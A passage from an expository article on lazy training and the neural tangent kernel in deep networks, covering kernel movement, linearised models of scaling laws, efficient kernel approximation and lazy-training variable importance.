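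Neither group could predict which regime would suit a given task. Geiger and colleagues note that theory is of little use for predicting how much the two regimes should differ.

### How far the kernel moves, and what it becomes

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) tracked a network's kernel during training. The change in the kernel, measured in the operator norm, peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and settled at 2.4 times. In the lazy regime, the change would stay close to zero relative to the initial kernel.

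A single ratio doesn't separate growth of the kernel from rotation, a distinction that Matveev and colleagues drew for deep tanh networks. A change this large rules out lazy training, but if the kernel only grew, the final training outputs under the square loss would still match those of the linearisation.

Litman and Guo also prove that, under the square loss, the change in a network's test outputs over any stretch of training is a linear function of the change in its training outputs, even if the kernel moves. One can compute this function before training if the kernel is frozen, but with a moving kernel it depends on the kernel at every moment of the run, so one has to train the network first. In theory the function predicts the test changes exactly, but in their numerical check the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative difference of 16.5%.

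Geiger and colleagues trained networks with α = 1, computed the tangent kernel at the end of training, and then trained a new linear model with that kernel held fixed. The new model had the same test error as the original network. But as with the kernel measured after a catapult, one has to train the network first to get this kernel.

### What people use the linearised model for

Theorists use linearised models to study effects that also occur in real networks. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) used one to explain why the test loss of large models falls as a power of training time, of data and of model size. They modelled a finite lazy network as a linear model on a random projection of the features of an infinitely wide one. In this model, the k-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls as k^(−b), and the contribution of the k-th feature to the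 target falls as k^(−a). The loss then falls as t^(−(a−1)/b) with training time t and, if a − 1 < 2b, as N^(−(a−1)) with model size N.

For training time and model size to limit the loss equally, the number of training steps has to grow as the model size to the power b. For b = 1.5, the best use of 1,000 times as much computation is to train a model 16 times larger for 63 times as many steps. This matches the observation that training time should grow faster than model size. Bordelon and colleagues also report that networks that learn features can have better exponents, so the lazy model reproduces the form of the scaling laws but not necessarily their exponents.

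Practical tools mostly linearise the network around its trained weights. One obstacle is the cost of the kernel. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that computing it for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on all 1.3 million images of ImageNet would take at least 4.2 × 10^19 operations and 1.69 trillion stored numbers. They reduce the cost in three steps:

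- They replace the training images with a much smaller synthetic set.
- They project the gradients onto a random space of lower dimension.
- They combine the projected gradients into a few representative ones.

The method was tested on a trained ResNet-18 and ImageNette, a small image-classification dataset. With 500 synthetic images, between 31 and 41 eigenvalues per class accounted for 95% of each class's kernel, and the spectrum fell exponentially. The spectrum of a randomly initialized VGG-11 fell much more slowly, as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's index. The two measurements used different networks and different kinds of images, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

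A linear model with only five combined gradients classified 76% of the test images correctly. It agreed with the network on 78% of them, so it is only a rough guide to the network's individual predictions. The procedure reduces the computation by up to five orders of magnitude. The kernel comes from the end of training, so the linear model's accuracy is not evidence that ResNet-18 trained lazily.

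Lazy training can also replace retraining. One can measure how important an input variable is by training the network again without it and seeing how much worse it predicts. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second training run with a linear one. It sets the variable to its average value, linearises the network around its trained weights, and fits the weight changes by logistic regression with a penalty on their size. This is lazy training with the trained weights as the starting point. Based on the inverse relative scale κ_h, it should work when removing the variable changes little, because the remaining error is then small and the weights don't have to move far.

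In simulations with 5,000 examples and ten inputs, nine of which affected the outcome, the method detected each of the nine in at least 96% of runs. At a significance level of 5%, it wrongly flagged the irrelevant input in 5.9% of runs when the true relationship was linear and 4.7% when it was not.

Singh and colleagues tested how accurate the linear shortcut is on a network trained to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They removed parts of the image and compared the shortcut's result with full retraining and with the crude alternative of replacing the region with its average value without refitting.

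| Region removed | Importance by retraining | Linearised estimate ÷ retraining | No refitting ÷ retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half of the image | 0.075 | 1.72 | 14 |
| Small square where the loops of the eight meet | 0.029 | 1.07 | 4.10 |

The linearised estimate is nearly right for the small square and 72% too high for half the image. One would expect this from a first-order approximation, since the network has to change more to make up for losing more information.

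The final linear fit took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. The 4.5 seconds doesn't include the 30 further fits used to choose the penalty strength, and those fits took most of the method's time. Singh and colleagues say that better optimisation could shorten that step.

The guarantee from Singh and colleagues covers networks much smaller than the ones they used. It requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √N/log N, where N is the number of examples. For 5,000 examples this expression is about 8, and the network in their simulations had more than 3,000 weights. The experiments do not violate the condition, because it limits growth and not the size of any single network, but the evidence for the good error rates comes from the simulations and not from the theorem. They list networks with more weights than examples as an open problem for their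 method, although most of the theory of lazy training applies to such networks.
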